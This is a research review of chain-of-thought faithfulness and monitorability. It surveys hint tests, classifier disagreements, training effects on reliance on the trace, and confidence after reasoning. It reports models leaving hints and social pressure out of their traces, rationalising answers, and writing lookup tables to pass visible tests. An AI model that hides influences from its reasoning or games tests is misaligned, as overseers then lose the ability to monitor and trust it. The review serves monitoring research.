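In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied what makes models better at answering without a trace. They found that models do better when their base model, the version that comes out of pre-training, has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better. Some changes to the architecture also improve this ability. They use the ability as one proxy for how hard a model will be to monitor, but call it imperfect. A model that could do without its trace may still use it. Overall, they expect traces to become less useful for monitoring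 as models get more intelligent.

The link with perplexity matters because pre-training aims to lower perplexity. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between base-model perplexity and performance without a trace, and asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their models. draganover also cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. This design lets a model take some sequential steps silently that an ordinary transformer could take only by writing down partial results.

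### Does the model mention the hint?

In hint tests, researchers plant a hint and check whether the trace discloses its influence. They count only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer.

The best-known figures come from Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard tests, MMLU (57 academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). According to Young's summary, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

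Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. One kind, which moved the suggested answer to position A, rarely worked. The other five consisted of added text, and models switched to the answer they suggested in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace in each of these cases depended on the hint to reach its answer. By this standard, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used per token explained only about 7% of the variation between models.

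How often the models acknowledged a hint depended strongly on the type of hint. They did so only 35.5% of the time when the hint was a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, but 79.4% of the time when it was an answer obtained through unauthorised access. Young describes this as a difference between social pressure, which models tend to leave out, and rule-breaking, which they tend to mention. He also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on logic puzzles, reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Traces may therefore be more useful for catching misconduct than for learning why a model gave a particular answer.

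Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for keywords related to the hint. About 87.5% of the traces contained them, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, which left little reason to repeat the reasoning there. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

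### The same traces with different classifiers

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate in Young's study was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applies different classifiers to the same traces, so the hints and model updates can't explain differences between the classifiers' results.

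Three classifiers gave different overall acknowledgment rates on the same 10,276 traces. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and gave a rate of 74.4%. The second began with the same search, then passed the traces without a match to a panel of three language models, and gave a rate of 82.6%. The third, the Claude Sonnet 4 judge, gave a rate of 69.7%.

| Hint | Cases | Phrase search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
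|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 1,531 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |

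The problem is clearest with the professor's hint. In 883 cases, the search-plus-panel method counted the trace as acknowledging the hint and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened only twice. Nearly all of these traces mentioned the professor, but the classifiers disagreed about whether the professor's opinion served as a reason for the answer. If a trace reads "The professor thinks it's 1987. Let me work it out. Mercury died in 1987", the phrase search counts it as acknowledging the hint, but a strict judge may not.

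The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the search plus panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Comparisons between studies that use different classifiers therefore mean very little, and even a comparison within one study may depend on the classifier.

Young doesn't claim that any of the three is correct. Under the strict standard, which sounds like the better one, the judge has to decide from the text alone whether the answer depended on the hint, and that is a causal question. A search for mentions at least measures something visible in the trace, though a passing mention is a weak form of disclosure.

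### Does a missing hint make a trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out a hint may make a trace incomplete rather than unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models. At least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted option came with a trace that didn't mention the hint. They then replaced each of these traces with an ellipsis. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Those answers depended on traces that counted as unfaithful under the hint test. But where only 20% of answers changed, the other 80% of the traces failed both tests.

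To see how a hint can work through a trace that doesn't mention it, they split its effect in two. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and trace $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the trace the model wrote after seeing it. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)\,], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)\,].$$

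Suppose the model normally gives 1987 a probability of 5%. If we add the professor's guess but keep the original trace, the probability rises to 25%, a direct effect of 20 points. If we remove the guess but supply the trace the model wrote after seeing it, the probability rises to 45%, an indirect effect of 40 points.

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every task, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. When tags in the prompt revealed the answer, the direct effect usually dominated, which suggests that the trace was closer to a rationalisation. These results show that an undisclosed hint can act through the trace, but not that a reader could have detected the hint. A trace that argues for the wrong option will push the model towards that option, and the reader still won't know that a professor's guess prompted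 the argument.

Their other argument is less convincing. They sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces would mention the hint, counting only responses that had switched to the hinted answer. With the professor's hint, this chance approached 90% for one model at $k = 16$ but stayed below 50% for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that compression causes the omissions. But the chance must rise with $k$ if any of the traces mention the hint. A model that mentions it in 10% of its traces has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts, yet someone who reads a single trace will find no mention of it 90% of the time.

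They reply that if mentions were merely random, the curve would also have risen for the less conspicuous hints, where it stayed almost flat. However, the curve would also look flat if random mentions were very rare. At a rate of 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1.6%.

Another weakness of Zaman and Srivastava's study is the language model that judged whether traces mentioned the hint. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Agreement was still high because most traces contained no mention. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests of reliance using only traces that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

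METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, likewise found in August 2025 that traces can be informative despite such omissions. Hint tests are a hard case for disclosure because a model can adopt a suggested answer without writing any steps. This is harder to do on a task that takes many steps, unless the model can carry them out silently. If Pachocki and colleagues are right, models are becoming more able to do so.

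### Contradictory answers without any hint

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for undisclosed influences in ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, then asked again with the two swapped. One question was whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts, although the correct answer is yes. In the paper's example of such an answer, the reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

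The study used 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. The version with lower accuracy had to be the one whose correct answer went against that lean. These conditions exclude most random mistakes.

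| Model | Share of pairs counted as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short reasoning budget | 0.04% |

The last figure represents just two pairs. It rose slightly when the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a much larger budget, because the model invented reasons for questions it had previously declined to answer. When they collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, about 76% of the unfaithful pairs still qualified as unfaithful, so chance explains some of the cases but not most.

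Arcuschin and colleagues believe that the models lean towards yes or no before they start to reason, and then find arguments to match. They probed the models' internal states and found partial signs of this lean before the trace began. They also acknowledge that the wording of a question could explain the results by affecting which facts a model recalls. The traces often gave different facts for the two versions of a question, such as different release dates for the same film. If the model recalled different dates, each trace could accurately describe how the model reached its answer, even though the two traces contradict each other.

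Their paper also describes illogical shortcuts in hard mathematics problems, where a model reaches a correct answer through a clearly invalid step and presents the result as proved. A case counts only if the trace doesn't disclose the shortcut and the same model classifies the step as illogical when prompted about it separately. The second requirement rules out cases where the model can't recognise the error. But the model may be better at judging a step in isolation than at detecting the problem while generating the trace, so the test doesn't establish that it detected the error at the time.

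### What each test can establish

None of these tests can show on its own that a trace is faithful, because each checks for a particular kind of failure. The tests also support different conclusions when they find a failure.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting or altering the trace | The answer depends on that part of the text | Whether the trace mentions everything that mattered; if the answer stays the same, whether the model ignored the change or repaired it |
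| Conditional mutual information | How much the prompt reveals about the answer beyond what the trace contains | Whether the trace causes the answer, and whether a reader could spot the influence |
| Reading the answer from internal states | When the answer becomes detectable inside the model | Whether later steps could still have changed it |
| Hint test | The trace leaves out a known influence | Whether the influence acted through the trace, and whether the model discloses influences nobody planted |
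| Swapped questions | A model's answers to two versions of a question systematically conflict | Whether a hidden lean or a difference in recall caused the conflict |

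## How does training weaken or strengthen the tie between trace and answer?

The tests in the previous section measure how much a finished model relies on its trace. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) studied how that reliance develops by training small transformers from scratch and testing them every 1,000 training steps.

### Learning from noisy arithmetic

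Each of their training examples consists of a prompt, one reasoning step and an answer. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so the numbers run from 0 to 96:

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96.$$

The original answer is 96, because 18 − 19 = −1, which is 96 modulo 97. Suppose we replace 18 with 30 before the model answers. If the model computes its answer from the written step, it will output 30 − 19 = 11. If it computes the answer directly from the prompt, it will still output 96. Wang and colleagues call the first stepwise reasoning and the second skip-step reasoning. In pure stepwise reasoning the answer depends causally only on the written step, and in pure skip-step reasoning it does not depend on the step at all.

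The researchers then corrupted some of the examples. With probability $\varepsilon_1$, they replaced one of the two factors in the prompt with a random number, and with probability $\varepsilon_2$, they did the same to the first number in the step. They always kept the original problem's answer, so a corrupted example might read 2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19 → 96, where the step is wrong but the answer is right. If $\varepsilon_1$ is 1% and $\varepsilon_2$ is 10%, a model that works from the step gets about 90% of answers right, and one that works from the prompt gets about 99%.

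At each level of noise in the prompt, the trained models reasoned stepwise when the noise in the steps was below some threshold, and switched quite abruptly to ignoring the steps when it was above. They also reasoned stepwise when the data had no noise, which is more surprising because ignoring the steps would have fitted those data equally well.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, a tendency of training to find simpler rules first. Computing the answer takes one operation from the step and two from the prompt. When they used prompts with three operations, the models kept relying on the steps at higher noise levels. (They also changed the modulus to 29 for this test, which makes the comparison less clear if the models with two-operation prompts kept 97.) In another test, they swapped the prompt and the step, and the models still used the simpler expression, which was now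 the prompt. A model seems to rely on whichever text makes the answer easiest to compute, so it would rely on the trace only when the trace has already completed part of the computation.

A single model can also change its method during training. With 1% noise in the prompts and 10% in the steps, the model first learned the format, then reasoned stepwise at about 90% accuracy, and finally skipped the step at about 99% accuracy, so more training made it more accurate but less faithful. In a mixed stage between the last two, the model spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers when the prompt and the step implied different answers. Its average uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its predictions, rose for a while even though its training loss kept falling.

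Wang and colleagues see this as the beginning of self-verification, because the model had evidently learned to detect the conflict. But it had not learned how much weight to give each side. At these noise levels, the prompt is right in about 91% of the cases where the two disagree, so a well-calibrated model would have put most of its probability on the prompt's answer. The rise in entropy disappeared when the researchers used five layers instead of three, and returned when they made the task harder with a modulus of 113. The timing of the stages and the final stage itself varied between random seeds.

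The paper also reports that models skip the step more often when the prompt contains a shortcut, such as a multiplication by zero. This result is less secure because, if the problem ends in a multiplication by zero, changing the step cannot change the answer, even for a model that follows the step perfectly. The shortcut problems multiply by 0, 2 or 19 with a modulus of 38. If these are equally common, such a model would keep its answer about 52% of the time after a random change to the step, and the test would wrongly count all of those cases as signs of skipping.

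### What outcome rewards do to reliance

All of this training was next-token prediction on fixed examples. In RLVR, the model instead learns from traces it writes itself. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of RLVR with two metrics.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is a version of the truncation test. Let $q$ be the question, $t_1,\dots,t_T$ the tokens of the trace and $y$ the model's answer. The researchers cut the trace after each token and record $p_k = p(y \mid q, t_1,\dots,t_k)$, the probability of that answer given the first $k$ tokens. They then compare it with $p_T$, the probability given the whole trace:

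$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\bigl(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\bigr).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and runs from 0 to 1 in bits. A model that memorised the answer 1991 and is certain of it from the start has a CIR of zero on the question about the song. If a model instead gives 1991 almost no probability for the first 40% of the trace and is nearly certain of it after that, the CIR is about 0.4.

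Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) asks whether a reader could get an answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the answer from the trace, which leaves $t'$, and have a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, work out the answer twice, with and without the question. With $\hat{y}$ for the verifier's answer, SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ:

$$\text{SR} = \mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat{y}(t') = \hat{y}(q,t')\bigr].$$

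SR does not measure support, because a clear argument from a false premise can score 1. It also suits calculations better than factual questions. The verifier can redo a deleted sum, but deleting "1991" from "Freddie Mercury died in 1991" removes the fact itself.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles and exercises. The model started with middling accuracy on all of them. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, meaning that cutting the trace on those tasks made almost no difference to the answer. Scores that started low rarely recovered. On a matrix-manipulation task, for example, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to vague plans that never worked out the intermediate matrices. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up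 with traces that read "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its prompt.

They attribute this to the models' ability to learn many of these tasks without using the trace. To test this, they trained the same model to answer directly. On tasks where both metrics had ended below 0.15, the model trained with a trace was on average 5 points less accurate than the one trained without. On tasks where either metric was high, it was 18 points more accurate. Similarly, the small models that Puduppully and colleagues trained solved most problems in their training range without a trace.

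The decline did not occur on every task. SR rose along with accuracy, and both CIR and SR rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest problems of the MATH dataset, training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. SR also generally rose for the larger Qwen2.5-7B, but the 1.5B model ended with low scores on most tasks. RLVR therefore seems to strengthen a model's reliance on its trace when the trace helps it get more rewards, and often lets that reliance weaken otherwise.

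### Supervised training and a joint reward

A trace can be useless because the task doesn't need one, or because the model can't write a good one. Yu and colleagues tested the second explanation on eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to zero. Before RLVR, they trained the model on the reasoning from a few worked solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the separate final answers.

| Worked solutions used before RLVR | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
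|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy stalled at around 30% without the worked solutions but reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of them. The model had reached the limit of what it could do without a good trace, short of mastering the tasks, and it came to rely on its steps once it could write useful ones. The models in the arithmetic experiments likewise used the step when it made the answer easier to find.

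Expert solutions are not always available, so Yu and colleagues also tried adding one of the metrics to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}.$$

The researchers estimated CIR from ten cuts per trace to save computation. Training with either reward generally raised both metrics, while accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Three more runs with the CIR reward confirmed the accuracy result, but the verifier required too many resources to repeat runs for SR.

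A model could inflate SR by copying the question into the trace, so that the verifier has it both times. The researchers therefore also scored the traces after removing paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. CIR rises when the answer becomes likely later in the trace, so a model could increase it by padding the beginning. After training, the traces contained more concrete steps and calculations, which suggests that padding was not the main effect, though their wording became less varied.

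### When a reward for reliance fails

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tried a similar reward without success. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a conversation between several people and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right about 13% of the time. Without a trace, the untrained model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have been silent. Adding a trace reduced this to 23.2%, but the model also missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken.

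The researchers trained the model with GRPO and the reward

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,\text{dep}),$$

where dep is 1 if the decision after the full trace differs from the decision after a cut one, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision thus earned 1, or 1.3 if it also depended on the rest of the trace. In the main comparison, decision quality (macro-F1, which gives speaking and silence equal weight) was 0.536 before training, 0.520 with a reward for accuracy alone and 0.549 with the additional bonus. These differences are within the variation between runs.

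Mendi and Bent measured reliance using a control that the reward lacked. Cutting the untrained model's trace in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, but replacing the whole trace with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%, nearly always towards speaking. Much of the effect of damaging a trace was therefore to return the model to its habit of speaking all the time. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is a better measure of reliance on content, because it shows how many more of its original decisions the model keeps when it has half of its real reasoning instead of filler.

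| Training | Gap between filler and half a trace |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| Reward for accuracy, three runs | 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points |
| Reward for accuracy and reliance, three runs | 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points |

None of the six trained models relied on the content of its trace more than the untrained model did. Mendi and Bent suggest that a flaw in the reward explains this. If cutting a trace changes decisions mainly by disrupting the format, a model can earn the bonus by depending on the presence of reasoning text, whatever it contains.

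This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not show it directly. If it is right, training should make the model more sensitive to cuts without changing the gap, but the paper reports the raw rates only for the untrained model. The training signal may also have been too weak. In about 15 of 16 groups, every output earned the same reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. A run with more varied outputs reduced this to about 3 in 16 without improving the decisions, but the paper does not report the gap for that run. With only three runs per reward, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

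The objection still applies to CIR, which compares whole traces with cut ones and has no filler control. A model that needed a long stretch of text before it could answer would get a high score, even if the content of that text didn't matter. The rise in SR is some reassurance, because a verifier could not recover the answer from filler. However, SR measures whether the content is useful to a reader, and the model may not have used it. A better check would be to keep the trace in place and change its content.

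### Changing what the model learns from

*Faithfulness as Information Flow*, whose tests check whether the prompt influences the answer only through the trace, also includes training experiments with a check of this kind. The researchers kept the ordinary outcome reward and changed how the model learns from it. Standard GRPO can strengthen any route from the prompt to the answer, including one that bypasses the trace. They tried four ways to discourage this:

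- The update mask stops answer tokens from reading the prompt while the computer calculates the update.
- The gradient mask leaves that calculation alone but stops the update from strengthening the direct link from prompt to answer.
- CoT Gradient lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update, so that the prompt becomes a less dependable source.

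The first test used Gemma 3 1B and arithmetic problems that included a Stanford professor's guess at the answer. The guess was right 75% of the time. With standard training, the model increasingly copied the professor and reached about 75% accuracy, but its traces seldom contained the guess. All four methods made the guess appear in the traces much more often. CoT Gradient also improved accuracy on problems where the professor was wrong.

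The paper counts a guess as mentioned if its value appears in the trace, which is a weak test of disclosure. A trace that simply arrives at the professor's number would pass. But the researchers also changed the number in the prompt or in the trace and compared the effects on the answer. With $S$ for the size of the shift in the answer's probabilities, their score is

$$\frac{S_{\text{trace}} - S_{\text{prompt}}}{S_{\text{trace}} + S_{\text{prompt}}}.$$

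The test changes only a number in the trace, so a model that depends only on having some text there would not change its answer. With standard training, the score became increasingly negative, meaning the answer followed the prompt. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the score stayed near or above zero, while FACT improved it less consistently. This is good evidence of reliance on the trace's content, though only for a small model and simple arithmetic.

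The second test gave Gemma 3 4B and 12B faulty programs to repair and rewarded them for passing visible tests. The models learned to write lookup tables that returned the expected outputs for those tests. With every training method, the 4B model soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The traces almost never revealed the lookup table after standard training or with the gradient mask, but they did so much more often with the other three methods, most consistently with CoT Gradient. In the paper's example, the trace contains the lookup table itself, so the model has essentially written its answer in advance. That may not be much of an explanation, but someone monitoring the trace would catch the cheating.

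In the last test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints afterwards. They compared standard training only with CoT Gradient and left out the two masks, which needed too much computation. The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints at similar rates. As standard training went on, the model's traces showed its use of the hints less and less often. With CoT Gradient, about 90% of the traces contained the hint when the model followed it. CoT Gradient made a kind of influence that was absent from training easier to see, but did not reduce it.

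### Blocking the prompt when the model answers

The masks in those experiments applied only during training. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, keep one in place when the model is in use. Their method has no reward. It fine-tunes the model on correct traces and answers, plus three altered versions of each example:

- The question stays the same, but a different trace leads to a different answer, which the model must learn to give.
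- The question contains a misleading cue, but the trace and the answer stay the same.
- The question is missing, and the model must answer from the trace.

On the altered examples, only the answer counts towards the training loss, so the model does not learn to write the misleading traces. After training, the mask stops the model from rereading a new question when it answers, though it can still read the options on multiple-choice tasks.

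The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on four sets of questions and scored each method by the geometric mean of four measures of reliance. CASE scored highest in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, on average 37% above the strongest alternative for each, with almost the same accuracy.

| Version | Accuracy | Score when dots replace the trace | Score when a counterfactual trace replaces it | Combined score |
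|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.962 | 0.165 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 0.078 | 0.994 | 0.217 |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 0.610 | 0.968 | 0.627 |
| Training and mask | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.976 | 0.646 |

Most of the gain came from the mask, and much of that gain follows automatically from hiding the question. When dots replace the trace, the model has little input left except the answer options. If it picked at random among four options, its answer would change about 75% of the time. The mask does force the model to use the trace, as intended, but it does so by restricting the model's input, which isn't evidence that training taught the model to reason differently.

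The counterfactual traces are a proper test of content, and the original model already did very well on it. It gave nearly the same answers without its trace, yet followed a trace that argued for a different answer. On easy questions, then, a model can be swayed by its trace even when it doesn't need it. StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, left more room for improvement, and CASE raised Llama's score on this test there from 0.612 to 0.834. However, the share of Llama's answers that changed when the researchers swapped the question but kept the trace also rose, from 38% to 48%, a sign that the question's direct influence grew. This may be because the mask leaves the statement to be judged visible in true-or-false tasks.

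By design, the mask also lets the answer draw on the model's internal states for the trace. These states form while the model can still read the question, and they can carry information that the trace's words don't express. The answer may therefore depend on them without depending on anything a reader can see.

### Training models to disclose what moved them

All these methods mainly aim at causal reliance. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) aims at disclosure. Its method rewards a trace if it helps a second model, the simulator, predict how the first model would answer a changed question. For example, the original question might include a professor's opinion that the changed one leaves out. If the opinion altered the model's answer, the trace should let the simulator work this out. If it had no effect, the trace should not indicate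 that it did. The reward does not discourage the model from deferring to professors.

The method relies mostly on rewriting. When the simulator predicts wrongly, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its trace so that the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful version more likely and the original less likely. With gpt-oss-120b, rewriting reached a given score about five times faster than ordinary reinforcement learning on the same objective, and worked better on cues absent from training. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, whereas rewriting left the length almost unchanged.

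Hase and Potts scored the results with the geometric mean of the share of real influences that the simulator detects and the share of unaffected answers that it correctly identifies as unaffected. For gpt-oss-120b, the score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of the influences after training, up from 12%, and raised false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Qwen3-235B also improved, and did far better after training than when the researchers only described the test in its prompt. Accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points.

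In one example, the user asks whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion, argued that the offence was minor and answered no. After training, it argued that the act was unacceptable, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and again answered no. The first trace mentions the opinion in passing, although Hase and Potts describe it as not doing so. Only the second trace presents the opinion as a reason for the answer. Young's classifiers disagreed over this same distinction between mentioning an opinion and giving it a role in the decision.

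To check that the information comes from the trace, they also ran a simulator that saw only the question and the answer. On the questions with cues, its score hardly changed, while the other simulator's rose sharply. The content of the traces therefore became more informative, and the mere presence of text could not explain the result. This control does not test causal reliance, though, because a model could settle on its answer first and then write an accurate account of why.

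The gains were much smaller when a model generated the changed questions, for example by asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this rise came from more predictable answers rather than better traces. Training on cues also did not transfer to these questions.

Training also helped less with cues against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt that marks an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, it raised the combined score from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that oppose one. The model became better at reporting some kinds of influence on its answers, which is useful for monitoring, but it did not learn to report all of them.

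## How does writing out reasoning change a model's confidence?

Several of the training methods above make a model's answer follow more closely from its trace. This also affects how confident the model appears, because once the trace has reached a conclusion, the answer is easy to predict, whether or not the conclusion is right.

### One trace out of many

Let $x$ be the question, $r$ a trace and $a$ an answer. Before the model writes anything, its probability of ending up with $a$ is an average over all the traces it might write:

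$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

There are too many possible traces to compute this sum exactly. The probability of the answer token is only $P(a \mid x, r)$, where $r$ is the one trace the model sampled.

Suppose that six of ten traces lead to answer A and four to answer B, and that after each trace the model gives 99% probability to the answer the trace leads to and 1% to the other. Then $P(\text{A} \mid x) = 0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 \approx 0.6$. A single output shows 99% confidence, although the model's samples split about 60 to 40. If A is right on 60% of such questions and B on 40%, matching that split, a single output is right about 52% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$), so its token probability is 47 percentage points too high.

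The entropy of the answer is about 0.97 bits before the trace and 0.08 bits after it. The model resolves the 0.89-bit difference while writing the trace, so the answer token's probabilities don't reflect it. When a model answers without a trace, the answer token's probabilities have to reflect all the uncertainty.

Confidence can also rise for good reasons. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem, while confidence after reasoning estimates the chance that the answer it reached is right. If the trace includes a successful check, the answer is more likely to be right. But the token probability also rises when the trace reaches a conclusion without checking it.

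### Token probabilities in vision-language models

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied how writing out reasoning changes confidence in models that answer questions about images. They had four open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answer either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. They also compared the standard version of Qwen3-VL-8B with a version trained to reason. The questions covered general knowledge (OK-VQA), visual mathematics (MathVista), expert-level problems (MMMU-Pro-Vision) and, as a control, pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet), where reasoning should help little.

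Their main measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The evaluator discards the least confident answers first and tracks how quickly the error rate of the rest falls. A score of 1 means that it falls as fast as possible, and 0 means that discarding answers at random would do as well. The measure ignores the level of confidence, so it does not measure calibration, but it matters for any rule that makes a model abstain when its confidence is low. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the scores were:

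| Questions | Confidence measure | Direct answer | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | Token probability | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| | Agreement of ten samples | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | Token probability | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| | Agreement of ten samples | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Token probability | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
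| | Agreement of ten samples | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| MathVista | Token probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| | Agreement of ten samples | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Prompting for reasoning made token probabilities worse at ranking answers for all four models on all four datasets, even where it improved accuracy. On MathVista, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.4% with a prompt to reason and to 80.3% with training to reason, but its token probabilities ended up almost useless for ranking. Welch and colleagues describe this loss as larger in the model trained to reason, though it was smaller on MMMU-Pro-Vision. The calibration error of token probabilities also rose in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, including from 0.047 to 0.200 for InternVL3-9B on MathVista.

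They attribute these results to *implicit answer conditioning*, in which the trace makes the answer predictable as it converges on a conclusion. In one example, the model's confidence in its answer of 3 inches rises as the trace approaches that figure, although the correct length is 2 inches. Confidence was lower when traces were longer, so length does not explain the effect. On MathVista, the probability of the final answer rose through the trace at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

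An equal rise in every score explains the overconfidence but not the worse ranking, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The ranking probably suffered because the scores bunch up just below 100%, where the remaining differences have little to do with correctness.

To test the explanation, the researchers masked every mention of the model's answer in 3,900 OK-VQA traces that contained it, then recalculated the probability of the same answer. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Masking an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210, so most of the loss on this dataset came from mentions of the answer in the trace. Masking the answer also helped on MathVista, but masking random tokens made the ranking much worse, perhaps because it removed parts of the calculation. This makes the control harder to interpret on that dataset.

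### Why agreement held up

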